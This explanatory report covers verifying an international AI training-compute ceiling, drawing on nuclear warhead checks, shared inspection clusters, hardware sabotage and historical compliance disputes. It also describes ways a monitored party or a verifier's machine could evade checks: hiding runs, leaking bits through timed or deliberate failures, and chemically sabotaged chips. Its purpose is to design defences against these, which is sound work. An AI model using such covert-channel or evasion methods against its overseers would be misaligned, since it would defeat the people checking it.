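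Either way, both sides have to trust the electronics. The owner fears that the device secretly stores what it measures, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) report that trusted devices had so far been difficult to build.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check in which nobody measures the secret. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

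In their scheme, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a set of detectors, which count how many get through at each point. That pattern would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with the count needed to bring a genuine warhead's reading up to an agreed total. Say the total is 1,200, and a detector behind one part of a genuine warhead would count 300. The owner preloads that detector with 900. If the inspected warhead matches the reference, this detector and all the others finish at about 1,200. The inspector sees nearly equal numbers, as if the beam had passed through empty air. If a fake lets 400 neutrons register, the detector finishes at 1,300, well outside the normal scatter of about 35.

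An owner might try to preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare one set of detectors for each item, including the reference warhead, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the items. An owner with nine fakes would prepare nine false sets and one true one, and would need the inspector to assign the true set to the reference, which happens one time in ten. If a mismatch also has a 10% chance of going unnoticed, the owner escapes detection 19% of the time. A second round reduces this to less than 4%, and a third to less than 1%. Cheating also risks exposing the owner's secrets, because a mismatch leaves features of the item visible in the detectors.

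Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the system. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. An arrangement of aluminum and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead, and a matching arrangement produced the flat result. Swapping the left and right sides, adding a steel cube or removing one each produced an unmistakable difference. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminum one was harder to detect. A genuine match would produce a result that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so a test designed to raise false alarms only 1% of the time would have passed the fake. The team used one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

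Other groups have since tried to make the comparison sensitive to what an object is made of as well as its shape. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports experiments with neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb. The owner places a filter in the beam, so the inspector can still learn a little, but at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. The method was intended for plutonium parts from a disassembled weapon, and its developers left the design of a system for an actual treaty to later work. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a way to record the measurement without digital hardware, so neither side would have to prove that such hardware can be trusted.

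Much of this research has looked for ways to check compliance without computers. That is impossible for AI, because the secret is a set of files and the check is itself a computation.

### Computing on secret files

Confidential computing already works between friendly parties. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model without seeing its weights or showing Google the test questions. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), each party approved the code, and the hardware attested that it was running that code. The encrypted questions and weights then entered a secure enclave, a protected part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

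But the enclave belonged to Google. A state in AVERI's position would rely on a machine its rival controlled and on security features that Baker and colleagues do not yet consider strong enough.

The alternative is a small computing cluster that both states have inspected and guard together. It may take in any amount of secret data but release only a short verdict. It only has to repeat a sample of the work, so the two states might have to secure 1,000 chips instead of the 30,000 at the site. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done.

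Harack and colleagues propose a larger shared data center, along with simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. They think states could have both within a few years of serious effort. They consider putting the shared data center on neutral ground, where neither state would control the building, but the inspected state would have to take its model weights abroad. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya prefers to keep the checking equipment inside the monitored site so that no secret file leaves. The verifying state must then leave its machines in a rival's building. States would probably agree to this more readily than to sending their weights abroad, because a state can replace a machine that its rival has tampered with but cannot recover a stolen model.

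### One exchange under the 10^26 agreement

The exact size of a training run can give away how efficient a state's methods are, so suppose the agreement lets the inspected state declare only that its run took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and started from scratch. A check based largely on Cankaya's design, which deals mainly with finished models, might go as follows:

1. During the run, the inspected state hashes its checkpoints, training data and code and hands over the hashes. The verifying state's network taps also hash the traffic. Their hashes leave on an optical fiber that splits in two, so that both states receive the same ones. The inspected state recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the taps sent nothing else.
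2. After the run, the verifying state picks 60 intervals between checkpoints at random and sends its choice into the cluster over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
3. The inspected state brings in the files. Each state has its own computers in the cluster. Both sets confirm that the files match the hashes, re-run the intervals, and calculate from the model and its data how many operations the whole run took.
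4. The two sets of computers compare their conclusions. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the cluster and the states investigate.
5. If they agree, the cluster releases one of a few messages that the states have settled on in advance, such as "consistent with the declaration".

The last step is the riskiest for the inspected state, because the verifying state's machine has just handled its secrets and might hide information in the exact timing of the message or in tiny variations in the light that carries it. The inspected state's equipment therefore receives the message and sends out a fresh copy at a random moment. A second copy goes back to the verifying state's machine, which checks that nobody has changed the wording.

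The verifying state gets the hashes, a range and an answer, but never sees the weights, the code, the data or the exact number of operations.

| | What it must trust | What it need not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state | Its own computers and relay; the cluster's shielding; the fiber splitters and one-way links | The verifying state's taps and computers |
| Verifying state | Its own taps and computers, though they sit in a rival's building; the wiring; the fiber splitters and one-way links | The inspected state's computers, relay and description of the files |

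Guards and inspectors are also a weak point, since either state might recruit them. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another.

States could use similar commitments to declare their sites. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes how a state can commit to a complete declaration at the start and reveal it in stages. On the day of signing, the inspected state could hand over a hash for each of its data centers, including the secret ones, and then reveal the entries one at a time as inspections and diplomacy progressed. It could not change the list later without being detected. The state would need to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise the rival could hash the coordinates of every suspicious building and look for a match.

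### Who built the hardware?

Most of this apparatus would be unnecessary if the two states had one computer that they both trusted. But at least one of them would have to trust chips from its rival or its rival's allies. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of parts of the silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope would probably not reveal it. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed for all but extremely simple chips.

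Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about joint vetting. Designers would publish the plans for a chip's security features, experts from both sides would study them, and inspectors would scan finished chips to confirm that they matched. Doing this reliably at scale is still a research problem, and a scan of the layout would probably miss chemical sabotage.

Random selection could help too. In the warhead check, the owner makes a batch of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses some to use and takes others home to test. If the owner rigged 10 of 20 detectors, there would be a 1.6% chance that five taken home were all sound. States could choose processors in the same way, but the method works only if the laboratory can recognize a rigged one. A laboratory could plausibly do this for the detectors, which are tubes of gel, but it is doubtful that it could for a chip with billions of transistors.

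Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on a processor that both rivals trust. Instead, each state would trust only its own computers, and the parts that both must trust would contain no logic. A fiber splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together. Either side could remove a splitter without warning and take it apart in a laboratory. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* follows the same principle. When it needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together by a "coin-flip" procedure, in which each commits to a number before seeing the other's. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

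The cluster also needs fast chips to repeat the training, and these are far too complicated for anyone to certify. Cankaya would put a small, simple computer in charge of them. It would give the fast chips the inputs but withhold the answer that the inspected state has claimed, so that a sabotaged chip would have to do the calculation and couldn't just repeat the answer. This protection fails if the chip can get the answer some other way, possibly through the inputs, which the inspected state supplies.

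Each state could bring chips that it trusts more than its rival's. China might use Huawei's and the United States Nvidia's. The two sets of results would have to agree, at least closely. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that got identical answers from several kinds of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of the calculations. Getting matching results from Nvidia and Huawei chips would be harder, and it matters for this design.

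Relying on separate machines looks more achievable than perfecting a shared one, but the states must duplicate their equipment, and an innocent fault in either set can stop a check. No working example exists at the level of security that rivals would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest includes surprise inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues judged the highest levels not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

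### What a short answer can give away

Limiting the cluster's output to a few words protects some secrets much better than others. The verifying state's machine could still send a signal by deliberately failing, which would block the verdict. Each such failure can leak one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate.

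At one fault a month, about 12 bits could leak in a year. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, come to 8 trillion bits, so they are safe from this kind of theft. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether the site has worked for a particular intelligence agency. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues more generally that a strict limit on how much information leaks does not limit the harm, because a sender can use what capacity remains to send the most damaging fact.

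Where the agreement allows it, the states could avoid much of this danger by keeping military and intelligence work away from the inspected files. They can also restrict what the cluster's programs may look for. In Cankaya's design, the small trusted computers can refuse any program not signed by both states. But Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to write new programs later and search old records for tricks that nobody had thought of, perhaps with the help of AI agents. That flexibility would make cheating riskier, but it would also make it harder for the inspected state to know what a program could reveal about its secrets.

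### Letting the inspected state check the inspectors

Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they have no right to know would not be enough. Before the agreement took effect, a technical body would test how much information each monitoring method leaked, including when a rival asked many questions or combined the answers with other data.

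The exchange described above meets part of this demand, since the inspected state sees a copy of everything that leaves. A permanent record would help with later disputes. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system for commercial AI services that keeps a user's data inside a protected virtual machine unless the software first logs the exact contents, the recipient and the reason for sending them. The user can read the log, and nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. On a set of AI agent tasks, the logging slowed an H100-based system by about 0.5%. The design relies on commercial chips' security features, so two rival states would have to solve the hardware problem before they could use it.

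The inspected state can audit what inspectors collect more easily than what they keep. If the verifying state promises to delete its records after three years, the inspected state cannot confirm that no copy survives, just as nobody can confirm that a state has deleted a forbidden model. Preventing secret data from leaving the inspected state is much safer than relying on its deletion.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. Daley adds that this does not establish filterability for a whole agreement facing a hostile state, and calls the claim that compute monitoring can achieve filterability a conjecture.

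Warhead researchers have the same difficulty. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring privacy by how much an inspector learns from a check, which depends on which details matter and what the inspector already knew. For AI, an inspector who learns which of ten equally likely size ranges a training run fell into gains about 3.3 bits of information. An inspector who was already 95% sure that the run was below the ceiling, and learns only that it was, gains less than 0.1 bits. These figures are exact, but the inspected state can only guess what its rival already knows, and it cannot audit what the rival's intelligence agencies infer from satellites and spies.

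### What METR saw at Anthropic

For a 2026 review, Anthropic invited METR to study how fast its models were improving, but METR could report only part of what it saw. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, METR spent about 11 weeks examining test scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training methods, figures on training compute and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

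Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said this meant the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish, the Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster.

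METR's researchers thus served as an information barrier, taking in secrets and giving out conclusions. Someone who trusts them has good reason to believe that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but someone who doubts them has much less evidence to examine. The access was still valuable, because METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating. An outside reader could hardly have established this.

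Even with deep access, METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It also changed its mind several times about what might hold back further progress as it received more detailed information. Reviewers who had received only the first set of figures might have reached a different conclusion, which is a danger of showing inspectors as little as possible. The danger is smaller when the question is narrow, such as whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations.

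METR could at least disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Inspectors under a treaty should have the same right. The treaty would also have to set the form of the verdict in advance, because Anthropic chose what to remove after reading the findings, and a state with that power could remove evidence of its own violation.

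Anthropic invited the review and gave METR the help of two of its best-informed researchers. METR worked largely from data that the company supplied, whereas a verifying state would have to consider that the data might be false and would want hashes and sensors of its own. Anthropic also risked less than a state would by opening its records, because METR doesn't build competing models or work with an intelligence service. And when Anthropic withheld something, METR could note the gap and continue. If a rival state withholds a file, the verifier can't tell from the refusal alone whether the rival is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a forbidden run.

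## What should a state conclude when the evidence is unclear?

Governments have often had to judge a rival's compliance on evidence that fitted more than one explanation. In several cases an admission, a defector or a war later revealed much of the truth, so we can check how well those governments judged.

### Findings that proved correct

The United States was right that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inland, like this one, could also help guide missile defenses. Nobody disputed that the radar existed, but Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American allies doubted that the matter was serious (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*). Washington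 still demanded for more than six years that Moscow dismantle the radar, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and dismantled it.

The physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the State Department and the Senate, calls the radar a clear violation that would not have helped the Soviets shoot down American missiles (Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Koch and colleagues write that the Soviets built it even though they were likely to be caught, because they expected a response they could tolerate.

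Washington also appears to have been right about Russia's 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested one, but did not publicly identify the missile until 2017. A year later the director of national intelligence explained the finding. Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over a short distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal alone, and the breach became clear only when analysts realized that both involved the same missile.

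Russia said the 9M729 missile's range was 480 km, just below the 500 km at which the INF Treaty's ban began. NATO governments endorsed the American finding of a violation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following August. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but a flight of that length would show that the missile violated the treaty. Inspectors played no part in the discovery, because the treaty's inspections had ended more than a decade before the United States first announced the violation.

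### False alarms

The American charge that Soviet nuclear tests were too large was a false alarm. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, based on their experience with tests in Nevada. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report by an international group of experts, explains that the young rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the older rock at the Soviet site absorbs less. The same explosion therefore produced a stronger signal in the Soviet Union, which led analysts to overestimate Soviet yields.

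Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. If the Soviet rock added 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 120-kiloton test would look like a 300-kiloton test.

The Carter administration introduced a correction for this in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* described the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, since it made tests previously estimated at 300 kilotons legal. It was reasonable to be suspicious of a government that cleared its treaty partner by changing its formula, but the correction was sound and, if anything, too small. The Reagan administration nevertheless reported "likely" violations in 1984. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such charges on a failure to account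 properly for the geology.

Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987 and saw the government split evenly. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a Soviet violation was probable, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary's office and the arms control agency did. Reagan broke the tie in favor of the accusation. In 1988 each country let the other's experts measure one of its explosions with instruments at the site, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the 1987 finding, because the accusation helped Washington resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

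The "yellow rain" accusation was probably a false alarm too. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use against the Hmong people in Laos and against people in Cambodia. Refugees had described a yellow rain that made them ill, and laboratories had reported toxins in a few samples. Other scientists concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. UN inspectors could not get into the area, and GCSP still considered the dispute unresolved in 2007. *Technology and politics*, Krass's chapter in the 1985 SIPRI book on verification, lists both yellow rain and the test yields as likely cases of misread evidence.

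The false alarm over Iraq had by far the worst consequences. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British officials said that Iraq had stores of chemical weapons and mobile factories for biological ones. They relied on satellites and human sources, and much of the claim about mobile factories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence had not been able to question properly. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. Searches and interviews during and after the war showed that officials had misjudged much of the evidence. Iraq had hidden large weapons programs before 1991, which made it easy to believe it was doing so again.

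### Violations that governments missed

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, and President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the leak in 1992. But Western governments did not understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. The program employed tens of thousands of people and had by then been violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, for 14 years.

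The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was skeptical of American accusations. He was right to doubt the yellow rain charge, which he did much to discredit, but his skepticism also made the infected-meat story seem plausible to him at first. He later led the team that disproved it.

A smaller miss involved the INF Treaty, in which the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own. The United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. According to Hafemeister, the Soviet Union had failed to declare 72 of these missiles, and American negotiators had not asked about transfers to allies, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany.

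Seismographs recorded the Soviet tests well, but analysts converted the signals into kilotons incorrectly, so more sensitive instruments would not have prevented most of these mistakes. A state checking a compute limit could make the same kind of error if it assumed that its rival's chips matched its own in power draw or utilization. The 1988 remedy would work here too. Before the agreement took effect, each side could run a known workload at one of its data centers while the other measured it.

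### How Washington reaches and words its findings

Congress requires the president to report every year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. A 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal said that no other country made such formal assessments, and that the United States would not make them either if the law did not require it.

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) describes who decides whether a state is complying. The State Department writes the report using facts from the intelligence agencies. It needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence, but only has to consult the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. As the dispute over test yields shows, the president can settle disagreements among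 them. The department has since reorganized its arms control offices, as their head, Thomas DiNanno, told the Senate in March (DiNanno 2026).

For each issue, officials set out the obligation and the suspicious conduct, then compare them. They call the conduct a "violation" only if they have determined that it breaks a binding agreement. If the facts or the law remain uncertain, they report a "compliance concern". For promises that are not legally binding, they write about "adherence" instead of compliance. Some earlier findings used phrases such as "likely violation". The table shows how the 2025 report worded four findings, with an invented counterpart for each under the 10^26 agreement.

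| Subject | Finding in the 2025 report | Counterpart under the 10^26 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, biological weapons | Has an offensive program and is in violation | The state trained a model above the ceiling |
| Iran, biological weapons | Activities raise concerns, because permitted and forbidden research are hard to tell apart | Some chips did work that might have been training |
| China, biological weapons | Too little information to determine whether it eliminated its past program | Nobody knows what became of an old hidden cluster |
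| Burma, nuclear weapons | Evidence does not support a finding of violation, but secrecy about past work is a concern | No sign of a breach, but old records are missing |

This wording lets a government record its doubts without making an accusation. But "compliance concern" could mean anything from a weak suspicion to near certainty, and readers often cannot judge the evidence themselves because some findings appear only in secret annexes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The 2025 edition finds that the United States complied with all its obligations, a finding that a rival is unlikely to accept on Washington's word.

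An international body might not settle such disputes. GCSP notes that the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing bar their technical organizations from drawing conclusions from the data they analyze, which leaves that task to the member states.

### Continuing to comply and accusing in public

A state that suspects a rival must decide whether to keep complying itself and whether to accuse the rival in public. These decisions require different evidence. The state needs enough confidence that it is not falling dangerously behind to keep complying, and it can judge this from everything it knows, including rumors and secret intelligence. A public accusation requires evidence that will persuade people who may not trust the state and cannot see its files. A government may therefore be too worried to relax but still lack a case it can make in public. In the meantime, it can step up monitoring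 and prepare a response.

A state can also withdraw some cooperation without abandoning the main limits. After Russia stopped carrying out parts of New START, the United States withheld data, notifications and missile-test measurements and blocked Russian inspections. It offered to reverse those steps if Russia returned to compliance, and it kept its own forces within the treaty's central limits. In an AI dispute, a state could stop sending declarations while keeping its training runs below 10^26 operations. But each side then knows less about the other, so the original doubt becomes harder to resolve.

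A government may be unable to prove what it believes without exposing secret sources. In the early 1980s the United States complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting radio data from missile tests that it needed for verification. Soviet officials reportedly asked which data the Americans needed. According to SIPRI, the Americans were reluctant to answer because that would have revealed how they collected and analyzed the signals and how much they depended on them. A state that learned of a hidden computing cluster from an intercepted message would similarly have to choose between revealing its source and withholding its evidence.

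A current dispute shows how little outsiders can conclude from partial evidence. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that earlier American reports had expressed only concerns. American officials then released details of a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan and called it a probable explosion, according to WSOC-TV's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. China denied the charge and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

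The test-ban organization's network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its head said that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that these were far smaller (CTBTO, 2026). According to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), their estimated locations were well over 100 km from China's test site. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. Washington may have better evidence that it has not shown, but other governments cannot assess it.

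### What a refusal means

American officials also counted China's secrecy against it. They said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* adds that the 2020 American report mentioned China blocking access to data from its sensors.

Refusing an inspection is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheating states refuse more often than honest ones do. Suppose the verifying state puts the chance of a violation at 20%, and a cheating state would refuse a particular inspection 80% of the time. If an honest state would refuse 40% of the time to protect its secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to only 33%. If the inspection exposes so little that an honest state would refuse just 5% of the time, a refusal raises that chance to 80%.

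Inspections that protect secrets help the verifying state even when the rival refuses them, because a rival that is complying has less reason to refuse. Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s was weak evidence that it had banned weapons, because Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspections even if he had none.

An agreement can also make refusal itself a breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest. They note that nuclear inspectors may already presume that a state that will not cooperate is hiding a violation. GCSP says that refusing to admit an inspector could amount to a "material" breach, which allows the other side to suspend or end the treaty. This rule removes the argument about what a refusal proves, but it is fair only if the agreement clearly specifies which requests a state must accept.

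### From a question to a pause

Baker and colleagues describe five responses to ambiguous findings, from mildest to most severe: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a precautionary pause, and partial penalties or threats. A case under the 10^26 agreement shows what each might achieve.

Suppose a rival declares a site with 30,000 H100s. It reports that over 100 days, 20,000 of them carried out one training run of 6.9 × 10^25 operations while the other 10,000 sat idle in a separate hall. If an idle chip uses a quarter of the power of a busy one, the site should have drawn an average of about 30 megawatts, but the verifying state's meter shows 40.

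The extra 10 megawatts would be enough to run the idle chips at full load. At 40% utilization they could have performed 3.5 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the level at which the state must declare a run. If they were used on the same model as the other chips, the model's total would be 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the ceiling. But a faulty meter or an inefficient cooling plant could also explain the reading. Suppose analysts had put the chance of a violation at 5% before the reading, and that such a reading is ten times as likely if the state is cheating as if it is complying. The chance of a violation is now about 34%, which is enough to justify asking the state about the reading but hardly enough to accuse it of cheating.

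When asked for clarification, the inspected state replies that its cooling plant ran badly during a heat wave and that engineers were testing the idle chips. Maintenance records confirm that the cooling plant used an extra 4 megawatts. The remaining 6 megawatts could still have powered an undeclared run of about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Asking the other side sometimes resolves a case completely. In 1997 the United States worried that a small seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site was a nuclear explosion. GCSP recounts that the two governments consulted, obtained more data and concluded that it was an earthquake. According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two sides had agreed under the 1974 treaty that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations but could prompt consultations. An AI agreement could use a similar rule for runs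 that accidentally cross a threshold by a small margin.

The verifying state now begins a **focused investigation**, using its normal methods more intensively at this one site. It interviews more of the staff, re-runs a larger sample of the declared training and measures how much power that training uses. The re-runs support the declared total of 6.9 × 10^25 operations and show that the work drew 2 megawatts more than the analysts had assumed.

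That leaves 4 megawatts, enough for a run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Even if engineers had secretly used that power to continue training a copy of the declared model, the copy's total would be only 8.3 × 10^25 operations. The investigation has therefore nearly ruled out a breach of the ceiling, leaving the suspicion that the state failed to declare a fairly small run. Baker and colleagues point out that such investigations also burden the inspected state, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

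The verifying state can ask for more intrusive verification, which would reveal more than the agreement normally allows. The checking cluster that both states guard could release more than a yes or no, such as a list of the kinds of work that the supposedly idle chips did. The inspected state could let more of its own employees compare the records with what they know. As a last resort, the verifying state's experts could read the code themselves, but this would expose the secrets that the system exists to protect. The inspected state might refuse all of this and say that the hall was testing equipment for its intelligence service. That may be true, so the refusal should count less against it than a refusal to let someone check the meter.

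The verifying state could demand a precautionary pause, with the hall's 10,000 chips kept off while the two sides negotiate. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, this would cost about $480,000 a day. Pausing the whole site would cost three times as much. A pause shows that no forbidden run is continuing on those chips, but it cannot undo a run that has already finished.

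The verifying state should not always work through the responses in order of severity, because a training run may take only 100 days, while the argument over Krasnoyarsk lasted years. If the meter had shown the extra 10 megawatts on day 40, when a run above the ceiling was still possible, pausing the hall for a week would have cost about $3.4 million and given inspectors time to look. The inspected state would probably accept a pause more readily if the agreement promised compensation whenever the suspicion proved wrong.

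Baker and colleagues suggest applying a penalty in part, or with some probability, so that a rival cannot build up a large violation from many ambiguous ones. Here, the agreement could subtract the unexplained 1.4 × 10^25 operations from the size of the site's next permitted run. An honest state would lose little, while a cheating state would lose about as much as it had gained. The public finding at this point would be what the American reports call a "compliance concern" about the duty to declare, since nobody has established a violation.

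The verifying state will find it easier to respond proportionately to unclear evidence if it has planned ahead. Koch and colleagues recommend identifying likely violations and possible responses before an agreement takes effect, although they admit that this is technically and politically difficult.

### When a company's breach counts as the state's

Suppose an engineer later reveals that a private company had rented the hall and trained an undeclared model there. The general law of state responsibility treats a private company's conduct as the state's if the state directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. Outsiders would have trouble proving any of these links, especially if orders were informal. A government could therefore let a friendly company do what the agreement forbids the government to do.

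A treaty can close this gap by making the state responsible for what its companies do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does this for space activities. Many arms control treaties instead require each state to impose the rules on everyone under its authority. GCSP explains that a state may then need new laws to prosecute companies and make property owners admit inspectors. American regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, require commercial plants above certain thresholds to file declarations and accept inspections.

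The stricter rule seems better for the 10^26 ceiling. A model above the ceiling changes the balance of power no matter who trained it, because the government could take it over. When a smaller run goes undeclared, it may be enough to ask whether the government required companies to report such runs and made a serious effort to check.

The agreement would also have to define which companies and data centers belong to each side. The INF Treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and the SS-23s in Eastern Europe led to an argument about which missiles that word covered. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, or an American one that builds a data center in the Gulf, could cause the same argument.

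A state is responsible for a breach whether or not its leaders intended it. Krass gives the example of CIA researchers who were found in 1975 to have kept biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed. The CIA is part of the American government, so the United States was responsible for the breach even though the president had forbidden it. A rival that knew about Nixon's order would still have had less reason to fear a secret weapons program than if he had ordered the researchers to keep the toxins.

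In the case of the rented hall, the government's next actions would be the best evidence of its intentions. If it stops the company's work, opens the records and prosecutes those responsible, the verifying state can treat the episode as a failure of supervision. If it protects the company and blocks the inspectors, it becomes responsible for the breach. In either case, the verifying state should ask for a pause at once, because the company could keep training the model while the two governments argued about who was to blame.

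## How much certainty do governments and researchers ask for?

Researchers who design verification systems mostly leave governments to decide how much certainty they need. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues say that political leaders must weigh certainty against time, cost and security risks. They imagine a system that verifies 80% of a rival's hardware perfectly and the rest not at all. In their view, whether a state could accept that gap would depend on why it wanted the agreement.

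A 20% gap is clearly too large for the 10^26 agreement. A fifth of China's roughly two million H100-equivalents could reach the ceiling in about a week, and a fifth of America's 14.5 million could do so in a day. The same gap might hardly matter if the two states had only agreed to warn each other of accidents.

States can also adjust how much certainty they get. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors can check hardware more or less intensively, cover more types of chip or add a second, independent system. Watching people is harder to scale up, so states that rely on it may have to accept less certainty.

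When researchers need to put a number on certainty, they often use 90%. Baker used it to work out how many chips inspectors must examine, and the IAEA uses it to plan its measurements. The figure is a convention and isn't based on an estimate of the harm a missed violation would do. In a later RAND paper, Baker and colleagues look for methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance", but only for computations that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller violations fall outside the system.

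### When one missed violation could be decisive

Some researchers want near certainty because they think a single secret project could decide the contest. Much of this debate is about Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains. They would track 98.5% of AI chips and, in the mid-2030s, pause at models as capable as human geniuses, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

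Even if 98.5% of chips were accounted for, many would still be missing. At present, 1.5% of China's chips is about 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. In the United States, 1.5% is about 218,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do so in two weeks.

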